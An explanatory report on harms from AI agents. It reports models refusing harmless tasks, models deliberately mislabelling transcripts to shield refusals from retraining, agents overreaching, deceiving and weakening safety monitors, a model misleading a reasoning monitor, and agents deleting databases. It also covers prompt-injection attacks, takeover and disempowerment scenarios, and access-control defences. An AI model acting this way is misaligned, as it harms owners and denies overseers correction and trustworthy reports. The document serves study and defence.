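| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 |

The results in the two columns are very different. A model that never sabotaged its employer's experiment might falsify records every time a dishonest owner asked, so a good score on one kind of misconduct is a poor guide to another. Many models also interfered with the experiment openly. Sonnet 4.6 interfered without permission in 11 of its 20 runs, but it told the team.

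These rates don't reliably rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and refined them against particular models. A low rate may only mean that nobody found a version of the scenario in which that model would behave badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro also suspected it was being tested in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, more than any other model.

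Claude models did badly in a third experiment, which matters for firms that use one AI to check another. Researchers showed the models transcripts in which an AI had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had followed those instructions. They also told the models that transcripts labelled as disobedient would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, that fell to 17% on the same transcripts.

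A stricter definition of disobedience cut the wrong labels to 7%, but Mythos Preview then mostly declined to give a valid label. Models from other companies seldom mislabelled these transcripts, but the researchers had picked topics that Claude tends to care about and did not look as hard for topics that might sway the other models.

### METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the most careful attempt to collect real incidents. METR compiled it for its *Frontier Risk Report* and adds new cases as it finds them, with 44 listed so far. It includes only incidents in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. This excludes honest mistakes, frauds that the user ordered and most prompt injection, so the catalogue covers only part of the harm that agents can do with the access they are given.

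METR scores each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stayed within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it got around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resisted people who were actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. An AI grader, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each incident within its tier, based on how hard a person would have found it to achieve the same thing (for overreach) or how hard the deception would have been to discover reliably.

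Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents in these incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had been using it. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases of a more worrying kind, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

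Neither scale measures damage. A person who found PocketOS's token could have deleted the database as quickly as the agent did, so an incident like that would rank low for difficulty even if it stopped many businesses, while a clever but harmless deception could rank high. This is reasonable because METR wanted to judge how close agents were to starting a rogue deployment. It makes the catalogue a better guide to the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about than to the losses of a building-materials firm.

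The sources also shape the catalogue. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from documents that Anthropic publishes with its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Claude models therefore account for at least 21 of the 44 incidents, mainly because Anthropic publishes more about what its models do wrong. Their share is not good evidence that they behave worse than models whose developers publish nothing. Using Opus 4.7 as the grader is also awkward, because seven of the incidents are its own.

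METR believes most of the 24 incidents from public sources happened in real use. This can include work inside an AI company, where engineers keep full logs and have the time and expertise to read them, whereas few of the firms that buy agents keep such logs or read them.

### How severe the record is

Agents already do harm with access that people gave them or left open. Two companies lost their live databases, Yue lost emails, and a maintainer faced a public attack. So far the harm has been small. PocketOS's 30-hour disruption is the worst suffered by a business in these cases, and an ordinary software fault can easily do more harm, as CrowdStrike's did. None of these incidents comes near a national emergency, and none is known to have bankrupted a firm.

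The worst conduct and the worst damage came from different incidents. Mythos 5's fake accounts and the false murder tip did no harm, and the agents that destroyed databases had no apparent intent to hurt anyone. The database incidents are more useful to an owner deciding what an agent may access, because they happened during normal work and a separate database or an access token with narrower permissions would have prevented them.

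Many of the incidents ended well because of something the agent didn't control. Replit's rollback worked, although the agent had said it would not. The police tip ended up as spam. The package site's security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly cite these cases as examples of the resilience they recommend. PocketOS had backups too, but the agent's request deleted them along with the database. Its customers got their records back, though it was a closer call than a firm with backups would expect.

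Most of the evidence comes from tests. This record includes 12 incidents, counting the four security-test incidents in Anthropic's October report separately and leaving out that report's smaller cases. Eight happened while a developer or a government institute was testing models. The other four happened while someone was using an agent for their own purposes: Replit, PocketOS, Yue's inbox and the attack on the matplotlib maintainer.

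Tests can exaggerate the danger. In AISI's test and in Anthropic's, the task was to break into something and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three main incidents, and that the automated reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked two. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the package incident because Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled the monitor too.

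Another reason most recorded incidents come from tests is that testers look for them. After its fourth incident came to light, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe. Nobody has searched customers' logs in this way and published the results. The public knows about PocketOS because its founder wrote about it, but a firm whose agent wiped its customers' bookings can usually keep quiet. If one firm in fifty went public, two published deletions would imply about a hundred in total. Nobody knows the real ratio, but the reports of damaged files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* suggest that small losses are common.

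AI companies also have reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after Reuters reported it. According to Bot Mutiny, Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May, and Google disclosed this only when the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

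The record is probably weakest on slow, quiet harm such as small overpayments, so the absence of reported cases is little evidence that they are rare. Even break-ins can go unnoticed. When Anthropic first reported its three incidents, it had made contact with two of the companies Claude had broken into, and neither had detected anything.

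## Whether many limited failures can add up to a catastrophe

PocketOS's disruption lasted 30 hours, and then its customers went back to work. If agents keep failing like this, one firm at a time while others keep operating, even a great many failures will be expensive and disruptive but not catastrophic. This pattern is largely why Narayanan and Kapoor are confident in resilience. A catastrophe would require the failures to combine. That could happen suddenly, if many agents fail together or trigger failures in one another, or gradually, if people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

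### A thousand firms and one shared fault

In the earlier example, 1,000 insured firms each have a 1% chance a year of a serious failure. Suppose that in such a failure the agent wipes the firm's records. If the failures are independent, an average of ten firms lose their records each year, and the chance that 100 or more lose them in the same year is less than one in 10⁶⁰.

Now suppose that all the agents run on the same model, and the only danger is a hidden fault in it that has a 1% chance each year of causing a failure at all 1,000 firms at once. The average is still ten failures a year, but 99 years in 100 have none and the remaining year has 1,000. The last row of the table adds a mixed case, where each firm has a 0.9% chance a year of a failure of its own and there is a 0.1% chance of a fault that hits every firm.

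| Invented case | Average failures a year | Typical year | Chance of 100 or more in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10 | About 10 | Less than 1 in 10⁶⁰ |
| One shared fault | 10 | None | 1 in 100 |
| Mostly independent | About 10 | About 9 | 1 in 1,000 |

A thousand failures in one week do far more damage than a thousand spread over a century. If ten builders' merchants lose their records, builders can buy timber elsewhere, and there are enough specialists to restore every database. But when all merchants lose their records at once, builders have no unaffected merchant to buy from, and most merchants have to wait for a specialist.

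Losses have been small so far, but that is weak evidence that a large simultaneous loss won't happen. Someone who watched the agents with the shared fault for ten years would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures (0.99¹⁰), and might reasonably conclude that they were the safest agents on the market. In the mixed case, the record would look almost exactly like that of independent agents.

Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. Firms give the same model different instructions and permissions, so a fault that empties one firm's database may do nothing at another where the agent can't delete anything. The CrowdStrike update is a useful precedent because the same faulty file reached millions of machines. It caused enormous disruption, but people knew how to repair them and did.

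Shared faults weaken safeguards too. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they all fail in the same circumstances, the chance is still 10%, so nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai were writing about methods of aligning AI, many of which they tentatively found to share weaknesses. The arithmetic also applies to a firm that uses the same model to do the work and check it.

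In *Scaling sameness*, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, points out that when agents share a model, one unusual input can lead them all to the same wrong conclusion with high confidence. Their supervisor may not notice the error because it looks like agreement.

Using more agents doesn't solve the problem either. If the errors of *N* agents have the same variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is:

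**σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)**

If 1,000 agents make independent errors, the average of those errors is typically about 3% as large as a single agent's error. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.2, the figure is about 45%, and adding more agents barely reduces it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) extends this reasoning to simulated financial markets, where agents' errors change the prices that all of them respond to next, so the errors can build up. It finds that more capable agents do not always make the market more stable.

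Financial regulators have worried about this for some time. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has warned that institutions that rely on the same models and data could all behave alike, and the Bank of England has said that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. Finance also has the best-documented cases of automated systems going out of control.

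### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program it had stopped using nine years earlier traded for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained the old program, Power Peg. Power Peg used to count the shares it traded and stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

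In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. This would have been harmless if Knight had deleted Power Peg from all eight servers, but a technician forgot to update one of them, and Knight didn't require a second person to check.

From about 8 a.m. on the day the exchange's programme began, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The seven updated servers then worked properly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

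Senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. While the router was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

Knight eventually stopped the orders itself. The SEC's report of the case does not record how, but the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. By then Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Some other investors lost money and some gained, but Knight bore most of the damage and merged with a rival the following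 year. It also paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

Knight's router did all this with access it was supposed to have. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* classifies the case as a robustness failure with no attacker. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that desk's system but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

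### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

At Knight, one firm's program malfunctioned, whereas in the flash crash many firms' programs worked roughly as intended and together briefly wrecked the market. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote at length the official findings by staff of the SEC and the US futures regulator, and add their own analysis of the trading records. The crash began in the E-mini, a contract that lets investors bet on the S&P 500 share index or protect themselves against a fall in it.

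| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | In an already nervous market, a mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading, at any price. |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | High-frequency traders and others buy the first contracts. Some of the buyers sell shares at the same time, which spreads the pressure to the stock market. The program sells about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini falls 5.1%. |
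| 2:45:28 | Buy orders are down to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to recover. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades go through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to where it started, and most shares trade at sensible prices again. |

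The selling program's target made the crash worse. The program was set to sell a fixed share of trading volume, so it sold faster when others traded more. During the crash, trading per minute rose to nearly eight times its earlier level, and the program sped up just as buyers were disappearing.

People still disagree about how much that program contributed to the crash. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, replied that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and a legitimate way to protect its investments. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders could.

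There is much less dispute about the five-second pause in E-mini trading. CME Group said its safeguards had worked as designed, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommended using such pauses more often. The pause was long enough for buyers to return to the E-mini, although many individual shares kept falling after its price had started to recover. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Kirilenko and colleagues thought such crashes shake some investors' confidence but probably do little to stop markets from directing money where it is useful.

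### How far AI agents resemble trading programs

Trading programs respond to the same prices within a fraction of a second, so trouble can spread among them almost instantly. Most AI agents are less closely connected. For example, the bookkeeping agents at two builders' merchants may never interact, and each takes seconds or minutes to complete a step.

Failures could still spread where agents depend on one another for money or information. Suppose bookkeeping agents respond to a late payment by holding back their own firm's payments until the money arrives. One firm's failure then leaves its suppliers short, and their agents stop paying too. If each firm that stops paying causes an average of 0.5 others to stop, one initial failure leads to two in total. If the average is 0.9, the total is ten. At one or more, the failures could spread until few firms are left to affect. A small change in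 how agents treat late payers could therefore greatly change the number of failures, and no single owner would foresee it.

Agents can also understand things that Knight's router could not. An agent with access to the staff mailbox might have read the 97 emails and told someone. It might equally have tried to fix the router and made the same mistake as Knight's staff. A language model does not respond identically each time, so its copies may also fail less uniformly than copies of a conventional program.

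The biggest difference is that one exchange handled every trade in the E-mini and could halt them all, while nobody can halt all the agents sending emails, paying bills and changing records at thousands of firms. A model's developer comes closest, because it can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. But this would also stop agents that were working properly, some of them on urgent jobs, and it would not affect copies of models that anyone can download.

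Markets also recover unusually easily. The next trade can correct a wrong price, and an exchange can cancel a trade, but nobody can recall a sent message or restore a database that has no backup. Trouble among ordinary agents would therefore probably spread more slowly than it did in the financial cases and take longer to repair.

### Simulated bank runs and hit songs

Researchers have begun to test how groups of AI agents behave. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, gave 15 agents deposits in a simulated bank. In each of 12 rounds, every agent stated how likely it was to withdraw its money, and the simulation used these probabilities to decide which agents withdrew. The bank paid them from its cash first, then sold assets at a discount to cover the rest. It could survive if enough depositors stayed, but every withdrawal weakened it and gave the others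 more reason to leave.

The bank failed in 77% of runs, although nobody had told the agents to destabilise it. With four of the seven models tested, it failed every time. In a second game, eight lenders chose whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets would pay off later, and the borrower defaulted in 83% of runs. In a third game, agents pledged money to a project and got it back if the project never started, and only 23% of runs failed. Hesitation did less harm there because holding back didn't leave the other agents worse off in the way a withdrawal did.

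Letting the agents make binding promises greatly reduced the failure rate. It fell to 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members had to leave their money in the bank unless they gave notice. The promises worked best when many agents made them early, before withdrawals sped up.

These results are not forecasts for real banks, because Fu and colleagues set the conditions so that each game could end either way, had a single model play every role within a run, and ran each combination of model, game and rules only five times. Human depositors also panic, as they did in March 2023, when customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a day. But the experiment does show that a group of capable agents can ruin a sound institution through individually sensible choices, so testing agents one at a time would miss the problem.

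In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people by adapting Music Lab, an experiment on how earlier listeners' choices affect which songs become hits. Large groups of agents recommended songs they did not know, and some groups could see how many recommendations each song already had. In those groups, a few songs got far more recommendations than the rest, it was hard to predict which ones would, and the results depended less and less on how appealing the songs were. The agents generally followed the crowd far more than people had, and were worse at correcting a bad start.

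An agent has nothing at stake when it recommends a song, so it has little reason to resist the crowd. An agent choosing a supplier or a bank would have more at stake. But the comparison with people is a reason for caution when a company uses many copies of the same model to replace employees who disagree with one another.

### Handing over decisions a little at a time

Catastrophe can come gradually without any agent malfunctioning, if owners keep extending their agents' access for reasons that are sensible at the time and eventually find they have given away more access than they can take back.

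Christiano described a version of this in *What failure looks like* (2019), seven years before his warning in Toronto. He argued that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure but badly for the things people actually want. For example, reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and increasing people's wealth on paper is easier than increasing their real control over resources. AI widens the gap between what is measured and what people want because it can try far more ways of improving the measured number.

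For example, a benefits office might judge its agents by how few complaints it receives. The agents could reduce complaints by treating claimants fairly, or by making the complaints form harder to find. For a while, officials who noticed the problem would correct the measure. Christiano expects that correcting such measures would eventually become too complicated for people, who would hand the job to AI systems that were themselves pursuing something measurable. Society would look prosperous even as many people sensed that something had gone wrong, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that it had.

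The second half of Christiano's essay connects this slow decline to a sudden failure, much like the joint revolt in his 2023 talk. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might cause a few automated systems to fail. This would push others into situations they had not been trained for, and any that had behaved well only to gain influence would stop cooperating. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure". He also worries that people who handle small failures well might never see a medium-sized one that would warn them.

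*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario driven mainly by competition. In it, companies start using AI to help managers, and those that automate most get ahead. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing then trade mainly with one another because they can close deals faster that way. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

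Regulators can't follow what the web is doing. Its goods are so cheap that harm to consumers is hard to prove in court, and board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time people agree that the web is a threat, they depend on it for their basic needs. The web keeps using up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen until people can't survive.

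Critch tells the story three times, changing who does what, but the ending is always the same. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks and regulators keep up for longer, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow faster, so stricter countries give way. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even if someone wanders off or a different person takes the lead. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would therefore not be enough, and he also wants people to work on easing the competition.

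Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why people might lose influence even if no law took it away. They think people steer society through governments' and companies' need for their work at least as much as through more visible means like voting and shopping. When they wrote, pay for work had made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Governments funded by oil have less reason to, and Kulveit and colleagues fear the same would be true of a government funded by taxes from AI companies.

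Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, the state and culture would keep one another in check. If AI took people's jobs, for example, the government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. They say this would solve the economic problem by making citizens dependent on the state just when the state needed them less. They add that each agent could be doing exactly what its owner asked throughout, so they do not think aligning individual AI systems would be enough.

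Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger case for the direction of change than for how far it would go. People in a country could lose some of their economic influence without starving. The paper calls the milder outcome relative disempowerment and the more extreme one absolute disempowerment, but the step from the first to the second depends on assumptions about competition for land and energy that nobody can yet test.

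### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) frames the disagreement as one between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, such as the takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

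Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. False information has made public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, household devices are easy to hack, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war. Society could have survived each of the earlier problems alone, but together they have left nobody able to organise a recovery.

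A sceptic can object that the trigger in this story is hardly a limited failure. An attack that blacks out three continents would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so the story is a weak test of whether small disruptions can add up to one. Kasirzadeh considers a different objection, that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies were growing again within about a year.

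*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI would advance without interruption while human institutions declined. This objection is serious for any scenario that involves blackouts and war, because chip factories and data centres need reliable electricity and international trade. It is weaker against Critch's production web, which maintains its own supplies.

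Kasirzadeh wants central, international control over the development of the most advanced AI to deal with decisive risks, and a network of bodies watching different sectors to deal with accumulative ones. These bodies would share information about small problems that might be building up, much as financial regulators look for strain across the whole banking system, because an agency that looked only at its own sector would not notice the pattern.

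### Whether people could stop or reverse it

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars suggests that competition also rewards reliability, which is one reason for optimism. Critch himself notes that companies have sometimes competed to raise their standards. But customers can only reward what they can observe, and they can't observe how many firms share a hidden fault.

Competition over reliability could make a shared failure more likely. Suppose 1,000 firms use a variety of models that cause a serious failure at 1% of firms a year, and another model does so at only 0.5%. Each firm reduces its own risk by switching to the better model. If they all switch, the average falls from ten failures a year to five, but a single fault could now reach every firm. That danger doesn't appear in any one firm's accounts, so none has much reason to pay for a different model.

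Another reply is that aligned agents would protect their owners. An agent that ran a company in its shareholders' interests would not let their drinking water run out, and would warn the board if competition were pushing the company towards something its owners would hate. Looking after people need not slow a company's growth much either. If one company reinvests all its profits and grows by 5% a year, and another spends 2% of its profits on people and grows by 4.9%, the first is only about 5% larger after 50 years.

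Critch answers that the handicap is mainly one of speed and matters most early on. A board that wants to discuss each major decision with its AI chief executive may lose deals to a company whose board has told its AI to go ahead without asking. Every board might want all of them to slow down, but any board that did so alone would risk losing business to the others. The boards would then lose control even though the agents were following their instructions faithfully. On this view, preventing that outcome requires an agreement among companies or countries, which better alignment of each agent would not provide.

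Agents might help to reach such agreements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could argue for people's interests and keep up with automated competitors. The depositors' coalitions in the simulated bank are a small encouraging sign, though the simulation enforced the members' promises. Companies and governments would need contracts, inspectors and courts to enforce theirs, and people with little money might have weaker delegates than the companies they deal with.

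The simplest reply is that people can take back what they have handed over. The owner of the building-materials firm can cancel the agent's access to the bank account immediately. Doing without the agent for good is harder. Suppose it saves the firm £40,000 a year, and competitors with similar agents have pushed prices down until the firm's annual profit is £25,000. If the owner alone goes back to a human bookkeeper, the firm makes a loss of £15,000 a year. If a law made every firm in the trade do the same, they could all raise their prices and survive.

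Reversal is therefore more realistic for a country than for a firm, unless foreign competitors keep their agents. It also gets harder with time. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs that AI seems likely to take, even before it can do them, so a government that wanted to bring back human bookkeepers might find none left.

Unlike most of the gradual argument, this part can be checked in advance. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. Those figures would measure how much people had handed over, but not whether they could manage without the AI systems. The owner could test that more directly by switching the agent off for one week a year and seeing whether the staff could still pay the suppliers.

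## Limiting what an agent can reach, spend and destroy

Switching the bookkeeping agent off for a week would show the owner whether the firm can manage without it. While the agent is running, the owner can limit how much damage it could do. Most technical limits work without a person or an automated reviewer judging each action, so they still apply when the model is wrong or an outsider has hijacked it. They also block some actions the owner would have wanted.

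The table shows how far each measure would help with four failures described earlier.

| Measure | Pays the wrong Harlow | Deletes records while tidying | Pays a stranger's false invoice | Sends the bank false accounts on the owner's orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access for one task at a time | No | Yes, if it can't delete | Yes, if it can pay only stored accounts | No |
| Keeping strangers' text apart | No | No | Yes, with a rule on account numbers | No |
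| Spending cap | Limits the loss | No | Limits the loss | No |
| Backups and delays | Yes, if someone notices in time | Yes, if someone notices in time | Yes, if someone notices in time | No |
| Identity, logs and revocation | Speeds up discovery | Speeds up discovery | Speeds up discovery | Leaves evidence |

### Access for one task at a time

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975. Companies have mostly applied it by job rather than by task. A bookkeeper gets every permission that bookkeepers might need and keeps them until they leave the company, because changing someone's access several times a day would be too much work. An agent's tasks arrive as text, so software can read each one and adjust the agent's access automatically.

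Suppose the owner asks the agent to remind three customers about late payments. A separate program reads the request, determines that the task requires reading the ledger and sending email, and issues a credential that allows only those two actions and expires in an hour. With that credential, the agent can't pay anyone, even if it makes a mistake or follows instructions in a stranger's email. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends such temporary access for high-stakes settings, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of to the agent's lasting identity.

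*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested permission limits on 600 written tasks from a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions, each weighted by risk. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted access that an agent with all 15 would have. With a small model added to predict which permissions each task needed, the reduction was 84.4%.

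That second figure includes some permissions the agents needed. The model withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of the 100 test tasks, and those tasks would have failed or gone to a person. Noyan had decided in advance that a system that blocks tasks should withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10% of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, came close at 11%, but it gave out unneeded permissions more often.

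A stranger who influences the wording of a task may also get the program that issues credentials to grant too many permissions. Even the right permissions for a task can be enough to do harm. An agent that needs the payment tool to pay this week's invoices can still pay Harlow Tiles instead of Harlow Timber. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tested limits on what agents may delegate, counts 14 cases in which the attacker wanted the same type of action that the user's task required.

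Finer limits help with some of this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests restricting both the tools an agent can use and the details of each action, such as the recipient, the amount and how much data comes back. The firm's agent could be allowed to mark a supplier as inactive but not to delete it, and to pay only accounts already on the supplier list. These limits don't restrain a dishonest owner, because the owner decides what the agent may do.

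### Why narrow permissions widen again

If an agent does 50 tasks a day and one in five needs a permission the agent lacks, it interrupts its owner ten times a day. The owner can end the interruptions by granting broad access once. Nobody complains about unused permissions, so they tend to stay in place.

Companies were granting more access than necessary long before they had AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's finding that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed. Neither figure is about AI agents, and there are few good figures on how many organisations restrict their agents' access. Some organisations may be unable to do so, since *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that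 current agent products offer only limited ways to manage permissions.

Limits on a coding agent's access can erode as its tasks change. With one common kind of token, an agent on GitHub can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can open. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two of these tools, both read-only, so a narrower token would be enough. But if the next task is to fix a failing build, the agent needs to change code, and the task after that may involve another repository. A user who has to issue a new token each time will probably go back to the broad one.

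Agents add to the problem by using more powerful tools than they need. In a set of 544 test scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, six of 11 models did so more than 30% of the time. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) reports a small experiment in which an agent running on GPT-5.1 did the same in four of ten runs, typically by using the command line for a task that needed only its file tools. An owner who relied on logs of the agent's tool use to decide which tools it needed would wrongly include the command line.

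Parkinson and colleagues propose letting an agent draw on a budget to borrow extra access for a limited time. The agent would see how much of the budget each option would use, so it could choose one that used less and return access it no longer needed. Whether agents would use this information sensibly is still untested.

### Harmless permissions that combine

The bookkeeping agent can read emails from strangers, send emails to suppliers, and read the payroll folder that someone left open. Each permission looks harmless, but together they let a stranger email the agent and ask for everyone's salary. Willison expects this combination to cause a disaster. On GitHub, text planted in a public repository reportedly led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

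Other combinations are harder to spot. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent with no access to a sensitive file may still be able to approve someone else's access to it. Goel describes a sandboxed agent that can start a company's release process, which then runs outside the sandbox with far broader credentials.

Reviewing permissions one at a time will miss harms that arise only when permissions are combined. An agent with 15 permissions has 105 possible pairs and 455 possible groups of three, and few owners will check them all.

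One answer is to ban dangerous combinations. Under a guideline called the Agents Rule of Two, an agent should not take in untrusted text, have access to sensitive data and be able to send or change things outside, all in the same session. Parkinson and colleagues build this rule into their prices. Extra access costs 1.5 times the basic rate once a session has one of the three properties and three times once it has two, and the system refuses any request that would add the third. Giving up access does not reset the count, because an agent that has read the payroll folder still has the salaries in its context.

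Ordinary bookkeeping needs all three, because the invoices come from outsiders, the ledger is confidential and paying a bill changes something outside the firm. The owner would have to split the work between sessions or approve the last step personally. Noyan's results suggest that such bans can block a lot of legitimate work. When the model that predicts permissions was not running, bans on combinations removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the access in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks.

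### Keeping strangers' text away from the payment tool

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a design called CaMeL that keeps the owner's instruction apart from text written by strangers. It uses two models:

1. The first model sees the owner's instruction but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the unread invoices, gets the supplier and amount from each, and schedules the payments.
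2. The second model reads the emails and fills in the suppliers and amounts. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and can check it against the owner's rules before using a tool.

If a stranger emails to ask for the customer list, the program can't send it, because it has no step for doing so. But the stranger can still send an invoice with a false account number, and the program will pay the stranger if it takes the number from the invoice. To prevent this, the firm needs a rule that account numbers may come only from its own supplier list. A supplier that has changed banks must then wait for someone to update the list.

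In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on newer models, without any such rules. They gave teams of agents 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and separately tried to hijack the agents with planted text.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that worked without CaMeL | Attacks that worked with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
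| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |

Fable 5's scores are low because it refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On the tasks it accepted, CaMeL cut the model's success rate from 91.1% to 84.4%.

The newer models lost less usefulness than Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, but they also gained less from the protection. GPT-5.5 lost 13 percentage points, though the attacks had not worked on it even without the protection. The protection is still useful, because attackers who adapt to their target have got past every leading model in a large public competition. Most of the lost tasks failed because the first model had to write the whole program before the data had been read. For example, an invoice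 that refers to a credit note in another email may need a step that the program lacks.

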